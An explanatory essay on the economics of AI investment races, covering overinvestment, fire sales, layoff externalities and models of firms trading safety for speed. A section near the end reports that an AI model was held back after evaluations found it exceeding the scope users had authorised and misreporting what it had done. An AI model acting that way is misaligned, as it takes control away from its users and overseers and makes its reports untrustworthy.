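How much firms spend depends on how the prize is divided. Suppose five equal firms compete for a market worth $200 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one winner takes everything, each firm spends $32 billion, for a total of $160 billion. Now suppose there are two positions worth $100 billion each, and the firms that miss the first compete for the second on the same terms. Each firm then spends $27 billion, for a total of $135 billion. The race is less wasteful when a firm that misses first place can still win something. Derek Clark and Christian Riis analysed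 contests of this kind in 1996, and Rungcharoenkitkul cites their work as well as that of Loury and of Mankiw and Whinston.

The firms in Rungcharoenkitkul's model also rush to commit money early, because this gives them a head start. They then have to live with their choices if revenue disappoints. The earlier shared-revenue example shows how a race makes such disappointments more dangerous:

| Revenue, compared with expectations | Joint profit if firms invested $100 billion | Joint profit if firms invested $324 billion |
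|---|---|---|
| As expected | $100 billion | $36 billion |
| 10% lower | $80 billion | $0 |
| 30% lower | $40 billion | −$72 billion |
| 50% lower | $0 | −$144 billion |

After a race, a 10 per cent shortfall in revenue eliminates the industry's profit, whereas firms that had invested jointly could have lost half their revenue before making a loss.

The more a firm borrows, the smaller the fall in revenue that will make it default. Each racing firm in the example invests $64.8 billion and expects revenue of $72 billion. Leaving interest aside, a firm that has borrowed $40 billion can repay the loan unless revenue falls by more than 44 per cent. If it has borrowed $60 billion, a fall of 17 per cent leaves it unable to repay in full. It then has to sell equipment, probably while its rivals are doing the same.

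A firm that invests more takes revenue from its rivals in a boom. If it has borrowed the money, it also adds to the forced sales that lower the value of their equipment in a bust, which is the fire-sale effect Lorenzoni describes. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that larger booms lead to deeper busts, that losses from fire sales grow with debt, and that early commitment through debt and circular financing makes a bust more likely. The boom can last only if AI turns out to be very productive.

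Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. In a baseline that the paper describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. This rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer additional purchases. In the shared-revenue example, making demand less elastic by lowering a from 0.5 to 0.3 also raises the ratio of actual to efficient investment for five firms, from 3.24 to 4.5, because extra investment adds less to the industry's revenue and more of each firm's gain comes from its rivals.

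The difference between 1.5 and 3 is large, and nobody yet knows how elastic demand for AI will be over the life of today's data centres. The lower figure is more plausible if cheaper computing keeps creating new uses, and the higher one if most customers soon have as much as they want.

The meaning of "efficient" matters even more. Rungcharoenkitkul describes firms as committing too much capital relative to the technology's social returns, a term that seems to include the welfare of everyone affected. But BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), an annual report chapter that draws on the same research, measures a narrower net surplus, the AI sector's total payoff minus its investment costs. A benchmark based on that surplus is close to the industry's joint profit and leaves out customers' gains beyond the price they pay, knowledge that spreads to other industries, and harm from accidents.

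If the estimate of 1.5 uses that benchmark, it does not show that cutting investment by a third would make society better off. In the shared-revenue example with a at 0.5, gains to outsiders equal to 22 per cent of revenue would offset overinvestment by a factor of 1.5, and gains of 73 per cent would offset overinvestment by a factor of three. Spillovers as large as those that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found could easily offset the overinvestment. Serious accidents would have the opposite effect.

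### How one failure could spread

*The AI investment race* also examines how one firm's financial trouble affects others. Suppose a laboratory collapses and repays none of the $12 billion it owes a cloud company. If the cloud company has only $8 billion of capital to absorb the loss, it fails too, and its lenders lose the remaining $4 billion. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that stress can spread from one AI firm to others through such chains of exposure, especially when the network is concentrated.

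Data on deals support the assumption of concentration. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found in *Circular relationships among AI firms* that 55.2 per cent of the investment that AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. When one AI firm invested in another, one of the two also supplied the other in only 16.1 per cent of deals, but these deals accounted for 46.4 per cent of the money. On average, they were about four and a half times as large as the other deals.

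Frost and colleagues also see ordinary business reasons for such deals. A laboratory needs a secure supply of chips, and a supplier may know more about a laboratory's prospects than outside investors do. The network analysis can trace where losses would go if a firm failed, but it is little help in estimating how likely the first failure is.

### Canals, railways and the dotcom boom

In its annual report, the BIS says the five largest hyperscalers are set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related investment across 2025 and 2026. It thinks the race may be driven partly by a belief that only a few companies with the best technology will dominate the market. In its model, stronger competition raises investment and lowers the sector's net surplus, which could become negative in adverse scenarios. One of these scenarios includes fire sales and the break-up of some partnerships between hyperscalers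 and laboratories.

Shortages can make the race worse. Electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce, so firms sign long contracts to secure future supplies. If demand is then lower than they expected, they still have to pay for those supplies.

The BIS compares the AI boom with the American canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Each earlier boom began with a real technological breakthrough and attracted more money than its eventual commercial returns justified. Investment then fell, and the wider economy went into recession.

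Van Nieuwerburgh projects that US data-centre investment will average about 3.6 per cent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than the country's canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecom booms took up. The projection assumes that builders complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, and a bust before then would make the total smaller.

These episodes show that investors in a useful technology can lose a lot of money together. They are weaker evidence that society invested too much, because commercial returns leave out benefits and harms to other people. Passengers and freight companies used railways for decades after the original shareholders had lost their savings, and the recessions hurt people who had never owned railway shares.

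The comparison also doesn't show how often booms end badly, because the BIS chose ones that did. Its growth rates are hard to compare too, because a whole country's investment cannot multiply within a few years the way spending in a single new industry can. The AI and canal figures cover spending in one industry, while the railway figure covers all investment in Britain and the 1920s figure covers all private fixed investment in the United States.

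The assets left after a bust may be less useful this time. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) points out that new companies could buy long-lived telecom equipment cheaply after the 2001 bust, whereas AI chips may be obsolete before a newcomer can benefit. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts a chip's useful life at one to three years, though CoreWeave's experience with its older chips suggests a longer life, at least while demand is strong. Buildings and power connections last much longer and, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, account for about a third of a campus's cost, so a newcomer could still acquire useful assets.

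A bust could also leave customers with less choice. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first. Fewer rivals would mean less business stealing, but the survivors could charge more.

High investment may also be a reasonable response to very high expected returns. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses companies' investment to infer how large a productivity boom they may expect. Its scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The same data centres could look wasteful if the boom adds growth near the bottom of that range, and far too few if it adds growth near the top.

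### Should uncertainty make rivals wait?

Such a wide range of outcomes seems a good reason to delay. In real-options theory, a firm that invests now gives up the valuable option of investing later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains that a firm should generally want more than a small expected profit before making an investment it cannot undo.

For example, suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Next year the firm will learn whether it is worth $18 billion or $6 billion, and the two are equally likely. Building now gives an expected profit of $2 billion. If the firm waits, it builds only if the data centre is worth $18 billion, so it has an even chance of making $8 billion, an expected profit of $4 billion. Waiting therefore doubles the expected profit, leaving aside the revenue lost during the year.

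Waiting is worth less when a rival could take the market in the meantime. If the chance of that is more than 50 per cent, waiting is worth less than $2 billion and the firm should build now. Its rival can reason in the same way. Together they would earn more by agreeing to wait until they knew what a data centre was worth, but each fears that the other will build first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this kind of reasoning to a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. One party becomes the leader by paying a cost I. The technology works with probability π, and the market is then worth V. The runner-up gets a share S without investing, and the leader gets the rest:

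leader's payoff = (1 − S)·π·V − I

runner-up's payoff = S·π·V

Tan's model also includes a catastrophe, but it harms both parties equally and so drops out when they compare leading with following. Each party rushes in once leading is at least as good as following, which happens when

V = I / [(1 − 2S)·π]

Suppose I is $10 billion and π is 0.5. The runner-up's share then makes a large difference:

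| Runner-up's share | Market value at which firms rush in | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $20 billion | $0 |
| 25% | $40 billion | $5 billion |
| 40% | $100 billion | $20 billion |

When the winner takes everything, firms enter as soon as they expect to break even, and competition destroys the whole value of waiting. They can wait until the market is much larger if second place is also reasonably profitable. Tan assumes that the runner-up in a race for AGI would get almost nothing. That may be true of a contest for decisive military power, but several laboratories now compete to sell advanced models, so second place in today's commercial market is worth a good deal.

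The formula also doesn't show whether racing or waiting is better in general. It compares payoffs at a single moment and omits the value of being able to wait, which Tan leaves for later work. Tan notes that Helen Weeds included this value in a 2002 model of competing research projects. Weeds found that if the outcome is uncertain enough, both rivals may hold back even though the winner would take everything. This happens only if the value of waiting outweighs the fear of losing.

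AI firms have other reasons to keep investing. Waiting is a real option only if the firm can still invest later, and a company that gives up its place in the queue for chips or grid connections may not be able to. Building can also provide information that waiting does not. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, which is about businesses adopting AI, distinguishes a limited trial from both full deployment and doing nothing, and notes that a firm that waits learns nothing about using the technology itself. A laboratory likewise has to train models to find out which methods work. This favours moderate spending on experiments over immediately committing to the largest possible data centre.

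Executives' remarks suggest that both forces are at work. *The Financial Structure of the Artificial Intelligence Boom* (Passmore, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, considers falling behind in AI more dangerous than spending too much early on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sounded more cautious in a February 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race*. He said that if Anthropic bought enough computing power to support $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Such statements are partly meant for investors, but the difference makes sense because Meta can cover a mistake with its advertising income and Anthropic has no comparable business.

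## Can price effects distort AI investment without any debt?

Investors can put too much money into a new technology even if nobody borrows and no firm is trying to take another's customers. One possible reason is that the investors will later compete with each other as buyers. DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer (2007), in *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts*, model rational, risk-averse investors who put so much into a risky technology that its expected return may be negative.

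### Why investors follow their neighbours

The argument has four steps:

1. People will later want something scarce, such as homes in a particular city, and its owners cannot sell it in advance.
2. Its price will depend on how rich the buyers are by then.
3. If most buyers hold shares in a new technology that succeeds, the price jumps and anyone who stayed out cannot afford it. If the technology fails, the buyers are all poorer and the price drops, so losing money along with everyone else hurts less.
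4. Each investor is therefore safer copying the others.

"Investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich," DeMarzo explains in Stanford GSB's *Research* (2007), a business school's account of this work.

An example much simpler than the published model shows why copying can make sense. Ten investors have $100,000 each and will later bid for nine homes. They care about a home more than anything else, so they all bid everything they have, and a draw decides between equal bids. A dollar invested in the technology returns $7 with a probability of one in eight and otherwise nothing, or 87.5 cents on average. Nine of the investors put in half their savings. The tenth has these options:

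| Tenth investor's choice | Wealth if the technology succeeds | Wealth if it fails | Chance of a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest half, like the others | $400,000 | $50,000 | 90% |
| Invest nothing | $100,000 | $100,000 | 87.5% |
| Invest everything | $700,000 | $0 | 12.5% |

The tenth investor does best by copying the other nine, whether they invest or keep their savings safe. When all ten invest, they get the same nine homes between them, and their average expected wealth falls from $100,000 to $93,750.

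This contest would disappear if the owners could sell their homes in advance at a fixed price. DeMarzo and colleagues attribute the overinvestment to the lack of such advance sales, and find that it increases with the risk of the technology. Their model therefore predicts the largest booms around innovations that will probably disappoint. The fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s ended in disappointment. According to Stanford GSB, telecom companies laid far more cable than anyone needed, and by 2003 their networks had lost more than 90 per cent of their peak value. But a race for market share or over-optimism could have produced the same bust.

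Haruvy's *Relative Performance Information in Asset Markets* found larger bubbles in laboratory markets when participants could see the highest payoff in their market. This supports the idea that people dislike falling behind. Haruvy suggests that seeing someone do better may make people feel that they have lost, and so take more risk. This explanation is psychological, though, and does not require later competition for scarce goods.

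The mechanism can also involve credit problems. *Diversification as a public good*, by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, presents a related model in which the owners of local resources cannot borrow enough to invest fully in financial markets. The investors who follow the herd need no debt in that model, but the owners' borrowing limit causes the problem.

### Are AI shares a form of insurance?

People might buy AI shares because they fear that AI will take their jobs. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, explores this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which AI agents mostly wrote from Chen's outline. The paper considers a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' rise by 20 per cent.

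AI shares therefore pay off when the household most needs money. If such a jump has a 1 per cent chance each year, investors pay 26.5 times yearly dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If one jump in five would cause human extinction, these multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because extinction would make the shares worthless.

Chen's model resembles that of DeMarzo and colleagues in one respect. Households cannot buy the private stakes of founders and early investors, or shares in AI companies that do not exist yet, so they use public shares as a partial substitute. But Chen's households fear losing their own income, whatever their neighbours own, while those in DeMarzo's model fear being outbid by neighbours whose shares have done better. DeMarzo's model would fit AI shares only if their owners expected to compete with people who had grown rich from AI for something scarce,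 such as homes near the best jobs.

High share prices also do not by themselves mean too much investment. In Chen's model, nobody decides how much AI capacity to build, and AI shares have a low return because they serve as insurance. Buying them as insurance could lead to overinvestment if high share prices made firms build faster, and if building faster made job losses more likely. Each buyer would then add slightly to the risk that everyone is insuring against. Chen's model cannot test this because the chance of a jump is fixed.

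A lack of insurance could even lead to too little AI. Chen argues that a sufficiently cautious household would block AI development that is likely to benefit it, because it cannot insure against the bad outcome. Chen notes that this result is incorrect as written and holds only if there is no risk of extinction.

### When firms automate away their customers

Firms that use AI may also harm one another by dismissing workers who would have bought their products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study N identical firms that each decide what fraction of their jobs to automate. Automating a job saves s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also reduces spending on the industry's products by

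ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ is the fraction of income that workers spend on those products, and η is the fraction of lost wages that new jobs or transfers replace. Each further job is harder to automate, at a rate that depends on k. The firms share sales equally, so a firm bears only ℓ/N of the loss it causes. It automates a fraction (s − ℓ/N)/k of its jobs, whereas the firms would jointly choose (s − ℓ)/k.

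Suppose seven firms have 1,000 jobs each, at a wage of $100,000. AI does a job for $30,000, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and 30 per cent of lost wages are replaced. Automating a job then saves a firm $70,000 and costs the industry $35,000 in sales, of which the firm itself loses only $5,000. With k equal to the wage, the results are:

| | No automation | Firms choose together | Firms choose separately |
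|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Change in profit per firm | $0 | +$6.1 million | +$1.6 million |
| Workers' income per firm | $100 million | $75.5 million | $54.5 million |

Both owners and workers receive less money than if the firms had agreed to automate less. Firms that foresee this still automate 65 per cent, because that is each firm's best choice whatever the others do. More competition makes the problem worse, while a single firm would bear the whole loss and choose the joint optimum. Better AI also widens the gap between the firms' choice and that optimum. If AI produces more per job than a worker, each firm automates further to gain market share, but these gains cancel out when all the firms do it.

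Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six policies. In the example, the gap they have to close is 30 percentage points:

| Policy | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Narrows it to 17 points if it doubles the share of lost wages replaced |
| Universal basic income | None, because the payment does not depend on automation |
| Tax on profits | None, because it reduces the gain from every choice in proportion |
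| Giving workers a share of profits | Narrows it to 26 points even if workers receive all the profits |
| Voluntary agreement | Narrows it to 5 points for six firms that cooperate, but each gains by leaving |
| Tax on automated jobs | Closes it at $30,000 per job |

If retraining led displaced workers to jobs that paid more than their old ones, the externality would reverse. Automation would then increase spending, and firms would automate too little.

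The benchmark in this example is joint profit, which again leaves out customers' gains. Each firm in the basic model produces the same amount whether or not it automates, so lower spending lowers the price for buyers who have kept their incomes. If displaced workers stay unemployed, society loses what they could have produced. But that loss is different from the fall in rival firms' sales, much of which is a transfer to buyers.

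### When prices do not fall

The externality is more serious if prices don't adjust. Suppose laid-off workers stop spending $1,000 a week at a restaurant. If the restaurant cuts its prices until its tables are full, other diners gain much of what it loses, and the effect is pecuniary. If it keeps its prices, it serves fewer meals, its cooks lose shifts, and no diner gains.

Farhi and Werning (2016), in *A Theory of Macroprudential Policies in the Presence of Nominal Rigidities*, call the second kind of effect an aggregate demand externality. In their theory, it arises when prices or wages adjust slowly and the central bank cannot make up the lost demand, for example because interest rates are already at zero or the exchange rate is fixed. Who holds wealth then affects how much the economy produces, and people ignore this when they make financial decisions. Unlike a pecuniary externality,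 an aggregate demand externality does harm because prices do not change enough. The two can occur together, and Farhi and Werning extend their framework to cover both.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, apply similar reasoning to automation across a whole economy. Automation shifts income from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners, who save more. If policy does not respond, total spending can fall so far that output drops even as productivity rises. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation produces a boom. Maintaining full employment might be difficult, because wages would have to fall relative to prices, which means higher inflation at first, and interest rates might later reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf do not predict a slump, but because of these difficulties they also suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes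 on labour.

Their result is the strongest objection to the layoff trap as a reason to restrain AI. A bank's former clerks make up a tiny fraction of any bank's customers, so the effect within one industry is usually small. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a single-industry model understates the problem, since laid-off workers cut their spending in every industry. But central banks and governments try to prevent such economy-wide falls in spending.

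Owners' spending also matters. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that owners either spend their extra income or save it, and that their savings finance investment, including data centres. In the seven-firm example, automation falls only from 65 to 61 per cent if owners spend half their profits on the industry's products. But that version leaves out demand from investment, which is unusually high while firms are building AI capacity. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) goes further and argues that demand would not be a problem at all, because extra production creates income and the central bank can add money. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes how this might fail if owners already have nearly everything they want and barely increase their spending.

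Even if the trap is real, it concerns how much firms use AI rather than how much laboratories and cloud companies build. Too much automation would increase the demand for AI capacity, but so would many uses of AI that replace no workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall as firms lay off many workers, since cheaper production would normally raise profits.

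### Dearer chips, power and engineers

AI investment can also raise the price of what other firms need. The higher price is usually a transfer to the seller, but it does harm when it takes resources from a firm that could use them better and cannot borrow. Suppose a medical start-up needs 100 chips for a project that would bring in $4 million. It has $3 million in cash and cannot borrow, so it can just afford the chips at $30,000 each. If laboratories' orders raise the price to $35,000, it has to drop the project, even though the project would still earn a $500,000 profit. A laboratory then buys the chips for a use worth $3.6 million, and society loses the $400,000 difference.

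Large chip orders can also help other firms. The higher price helps a small supplier that needs cash to expand, and the orders will later put more used chips on the market, which helps start-ups. So a rise in chip prices does not show that firms are investing too much. One would have to know whether the firms that drop out had better projects than the buyers, and whether they dropped out because they lacked credit.

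When a laboratory hires a university researcher at twice the salary, the extra pay is a transfer to the researcher. But if the researcher would have published work that many others could use, society loses the benefit of that work. The university cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it cannot match the laboratory's offer. This is a lost knowledge spillover rather than a pecuniary externality.

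Electricity pricing can distort investment more directly. Suppose a data centre needs a new power line that costs $100 million, and the regulator divides the cost among all customers in proportion to the power they use. If the data centre uses 10 per cent of the power, it pays $10 million and other customers pay $90 million. The developer may then build the data centre even if it is worth less than the line costs. Charging the data centre for the whole line would correct this without limiting AI investment in general.

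Scarcity may also lead firms to buy more than they need. A cloud company may reserve scarce chips or power to rent out later, much as the debt-free firms in He and Kondor's model overbuild in a boom. Part of the company's profit then comes at the next user's expense.

### Lower wages

AI may lower wages as well as raise the price of chips. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2019), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz distinguish the profits that innovators earn from the redistribution that innovations cause by changing wages and other prices. Taxes could in principle fund compensation for workers whose wages fall and leave everyone better off, but in practice those workers may receive nothing.

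Suppose an innovation lowers the pay of 1,000 workers by $10,000 each and saves $2 million in materials. The workers lose $10 million and the employers gain $12 million. If an extra dollar is worth 30 per cent more to the workers than to the employers, the workers' loss counts as $13 million, and the innovation does $1 million more harm than good. The employers count only their own $12 million gain.

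This is the soundest of these reasons for calling AI investment excessive by the standard of a constrained planner. The missing market is real, because hardly anyone can buy insurance against a lasting fall in the value of their skills, and the argument doesn't require a slump or investors who copy each other. It does depend on how far AI lowers wages and how much of that loss cheaper products offset. It also applies only to AI investment that replaces workers, since AI that makes workers more productive may raise their pay. If a government can compensate workers cheaply, society can keep the $2 million saving, so the case for investing less is strongest where compensation is expensive or unlikely.

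## Is the danger from racing on safety a pecuniary externality?

Lower wages and higher chip prices do net harm only if the market has some other flaw, such as missing insurance or a borrowing limit. An AI accident that injures outsiders is a technological externality, which does net harm even without such a flaw. It would justify intervention even if no AI firm had any debt.

### Classifying the harm

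Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to cancel a week of operations. The harm doesn't work through prices, because the patients would suffer just as much if every price stayed the same.

If the hospital had bought the agent, it could have asked for a warranty or a lower price, which would have given the developer a reason to consider the risk. A hospital that has no dealings with the developer cannot do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, appear late or are hard to trace.

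Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because if the hospital is fully insured, its insurer pays for the damage, not the developer. A court could make the developer pay, but it cannot collect more than the developer owns.

Prices can still matter before and after the attack. The developer may have hurried because it was competing for revenue. Afterwards, news of the attack might lower share prices and tighten credit for unrelated firms, which would be a pecuniary effect. But a planner would want to prevent the attack even if it had no effect on share prices.

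### Five firms and one shared risk

Suppose five firms are worth $1 trillion each. A disaster would destroy all of them and cost society $100 trillion in total. One firm is considering an investment that raises the probability of disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The expected cost is $10 billion, but the firm counts only the risk to its own value:

| Who decides | Expected cost the decision-maker bears | Expected cost left to others |
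|---|---|---|
| One of the five firms | $0.1 billion | $9.9 billion |
| A merger of all five | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion |
| A planner acting for everyone | $10 billion | $0 |

If the investment earns the firm $2 billion and benefits customers by $3 billion, it does more harm than good, yet both the single firm and the merged one would go ahead. If customers gained $9 billion instead, the investment would be worth making despite the risk. So the externality is a reason to make firms pay for the risk, but not to forbid every risky investment.

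A merger would end the contest for market share, but outsiders would still bear 95 per cent of the expected loss. In the earlier fire-sale example, the wedge disappeared when only four firms shared the debt. Here the number of firms makes little difference, because most of the victims are not AI firms.

The credit-boom models still describe part of the problem. Each firm in an AI race takes the risk created by its rivals as given, although the firms together raise it, just as each borrower in a credit boom takes asset prices as given, although the borrowers together push them down. Suppose each of the five firms can earn $0.3 billion from the investment. Each counts only the $0.1 billion expected cost to itself of the risk it adds, so it goes ahead. Together they raise the probability of disaster by 0.05 percentage points, which costs each firm $0.5 billion in expected value. All five are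 worse off in expectation, even before counting the harm to outsiders.

A firm may ignore even its own $0.1 billion if it believes a rival would take the same risk anyway. This is why the catastrophe drops out of Tan's comparison between leading and following. The belief matters a great deal, because one firm's restraint is valuable only if it makes the disaster less likely rather than just changing who causes it.

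### Speed against safety

Formal models of this race go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Teams of differing ability choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The danger grows with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how bad each team considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reused the idea of enmity. The 2016 paper also found that teams could take more risks if they knew one another's abilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that such knowledge can increase or reduce the danger, since rivals may cut corners if they learn that they are close but race less hard if they learn that they are far apart.

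*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

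A much simpler example shows why. N equal firms share a fixed pool of resources. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe is the fraction of its own resources that it spends on safety. To maximise its chance of winning with a safe system, each firm spends a fraction

(N − 1)/(2N − 1)

of its resources on speed. This comes to 33 per cent for two firms, 44 per cent for five and 47 per cent for ten, and the probability of disaster rises by the same amounts. A single firm would spend nothing on speed, because the example leaves out the cost of delay.

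Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI.

Suppose the winner of the race gains $1 trillion if its AGI is safe, and a disaster costs every firm $1 trillion, whoever causes it. If the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, the winner's expected loss is $200 billion, so two rivals would both prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that stays out while its rival builds AGI has an expected loss of $600 billion, and joining the race with an even chance of winning reduces that to $400 billion. According to UChicago Harris (2026), a university's account of the research, this may help explain why some AI executives invest billions while calling for regulation. A rule that slowed every firm would reduce the pressure on each to race.

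More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only when the number of competitors is below the critical size, because firms can then use the extra resources for safety as well as speed. Above that size, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry, although the delay might still be valuable.

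The paper finds that four policies can help in some circumstances: having fewer firms, regulating resources, helping firms commit to caution, and setting up a cautious public developer. The last two work in a similar way, by giving other firms less reason to race. In the example above, if the rival's chance of causing a disaster were 10 per cent rather than 60, staying out would cost the other firm $100 billion, while racing with its own unsafe system would cost it $150 billion, so it would do better to stay out. But the rival's promise has to be believable, and a public developer has to stay cautious even when it falls behind.

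Having fewer firms reduces the pressure to hurry, but it doesn't make the remaining firms count the harm to outsiders, as the merger example shows. They could also charge customers more. The trade-off is less strict in practice than in the model, because some safety work, such as making an agent follow instructions, also improves the product.

Firms might also slow down without any policy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises over time. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold but race when they are far above it. Faster progress on safety doesn't rule out a race, even if the threshold rises almost as fast as firms can develop.

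*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers risks that are high relative to profits. Each firm then wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the firms cannot observe each other well, each may keep going, hoping the other will give up first. Self-interest can therefore produce some restraint, but firms that count only their own profits will accept more risk than the public would.

### Releasing too early or waiting for a rival

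A firm can also take a risk by releasing a finished system before it has tested it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this decision with two firms and two periods:

1. Each firm has a system that may be unsafe. The two systems' flaws may be related, for example because both build on similar models.
2. A firm can release its system in the first period, which reveals to everyone whether it is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm pays for part of the damage and withdraws it.
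3. A firm that waits can test its system privately. The test never rejects a safe system, but it may miss an unsafe one.
4. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

The table applies their formulas to two cases. In each, the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe, the whole market is worth $10 billion per period to firms with safe systems, and a firm pays $10 billion if its unsafe system is the only one on the market. In the first case, the chance that the systems are unsafe is 55 per cent, the test is perfect, and an early leader keeps 80 per cent of the market. In the second, the chance is 60 per cent, the test detects 70 per cent of unsafe systems, and the leader keeps 60 per cent.

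| Expected profit | Large head start, perfect test | Small head start, imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait: each firm | $2.25 billion | $0.47 billion |
| Both release early: each firm | $1.75 billion | $1.00 billion |
| Only one releases early: that firm | $2.60 billion | $0.40 billion |
| Only one releases early: the firm that waits | $0.90 billion | $1.60 billion |

In the first case, each firm does better by releasing early whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release early, although both would earn more if both waited. In the second case, each firm does better by waiting and learning from its rival's release, so both wait, although both would earn more if both released early.

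Whether the firms race depends partly on the size of the head start. If the leader kept 70 per cent of the market in the first case, each firm would want to do whatever its rival did. Both might then release early just because each expected the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 60 per cent, both would wait. Related flaws also encourage a race, because they make it more likely that both systems are safe, and a head start is worth most when the rival's system is safe too.

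These comparisons use joint profit as the benchmark. If unsafe systems do enough harm to society, and the two periods count about equally, no firm should release early. Waiting for a rival then reduces the firms' profit but protects the public.

Choi and colleagues would first correct the firms' liability. If a safe system earns its developer a profit B and gives customers a benefit C, and an unsafe one costs society D, the developer should pay

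L = D × B/(B + C)

For example, if B is $10 billion, C is $30 billion and D is $200 billion, the developer should pay $50 billion. Making it pay the full $200 billion would make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive the customers' $30 billion. But with the same ratio of benefits, the developer would have to pay $25 trillion for a $100 trillion disaster, far more than a $1 trillion firm owns.

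The right liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm may still want to release before its rival. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest reducing the leader's advantage and encouraging more varied technology, for instance by supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That proposal is hard to reconcile with their assumption that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system, since nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If these measures are not enough, they see a case for direct regulation.

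### OpenAI's decision to hold back a model

Firms sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One concerned staying within the scope a user had authorised, and the other reporting what the model had done.

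The decision is good evidence that firms bear some of the losses from unsafe AI, and that competition doesn't force them to release everything they build. But these faults would also have annoyed paying customers, who want an agent that stays within its instructions and reports honestly, so the case is weaker evidence of how a firm would treat a risk that fell only on outsiders. Suppose holding back a model cost a $1 trillion firm $500 million in profit. Avoiding a 0.01 percentage point risk of a disaster that wiped out the firm would be worth only $100 million to it, so it would need other reasons to hold the model back. Waiting also cost OpenAI less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and could keep selling it.

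### Does heavy use of AI work like debt?

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) applies the language of credit booms to people who rely on AI. "Cognitive capital" is a person's ability to reason and check work unaided. "Cognitive debt" is the work a person has produced with AI but could not reproduce or check alone. The leverage ratio is total debt divided by total capital. If people together have 50 units of capital and 20 of debt, the ratio is 0.4. If their capital falls to 40 as their skills decline and their debt grows to 60, the ratio rises to 1.5.

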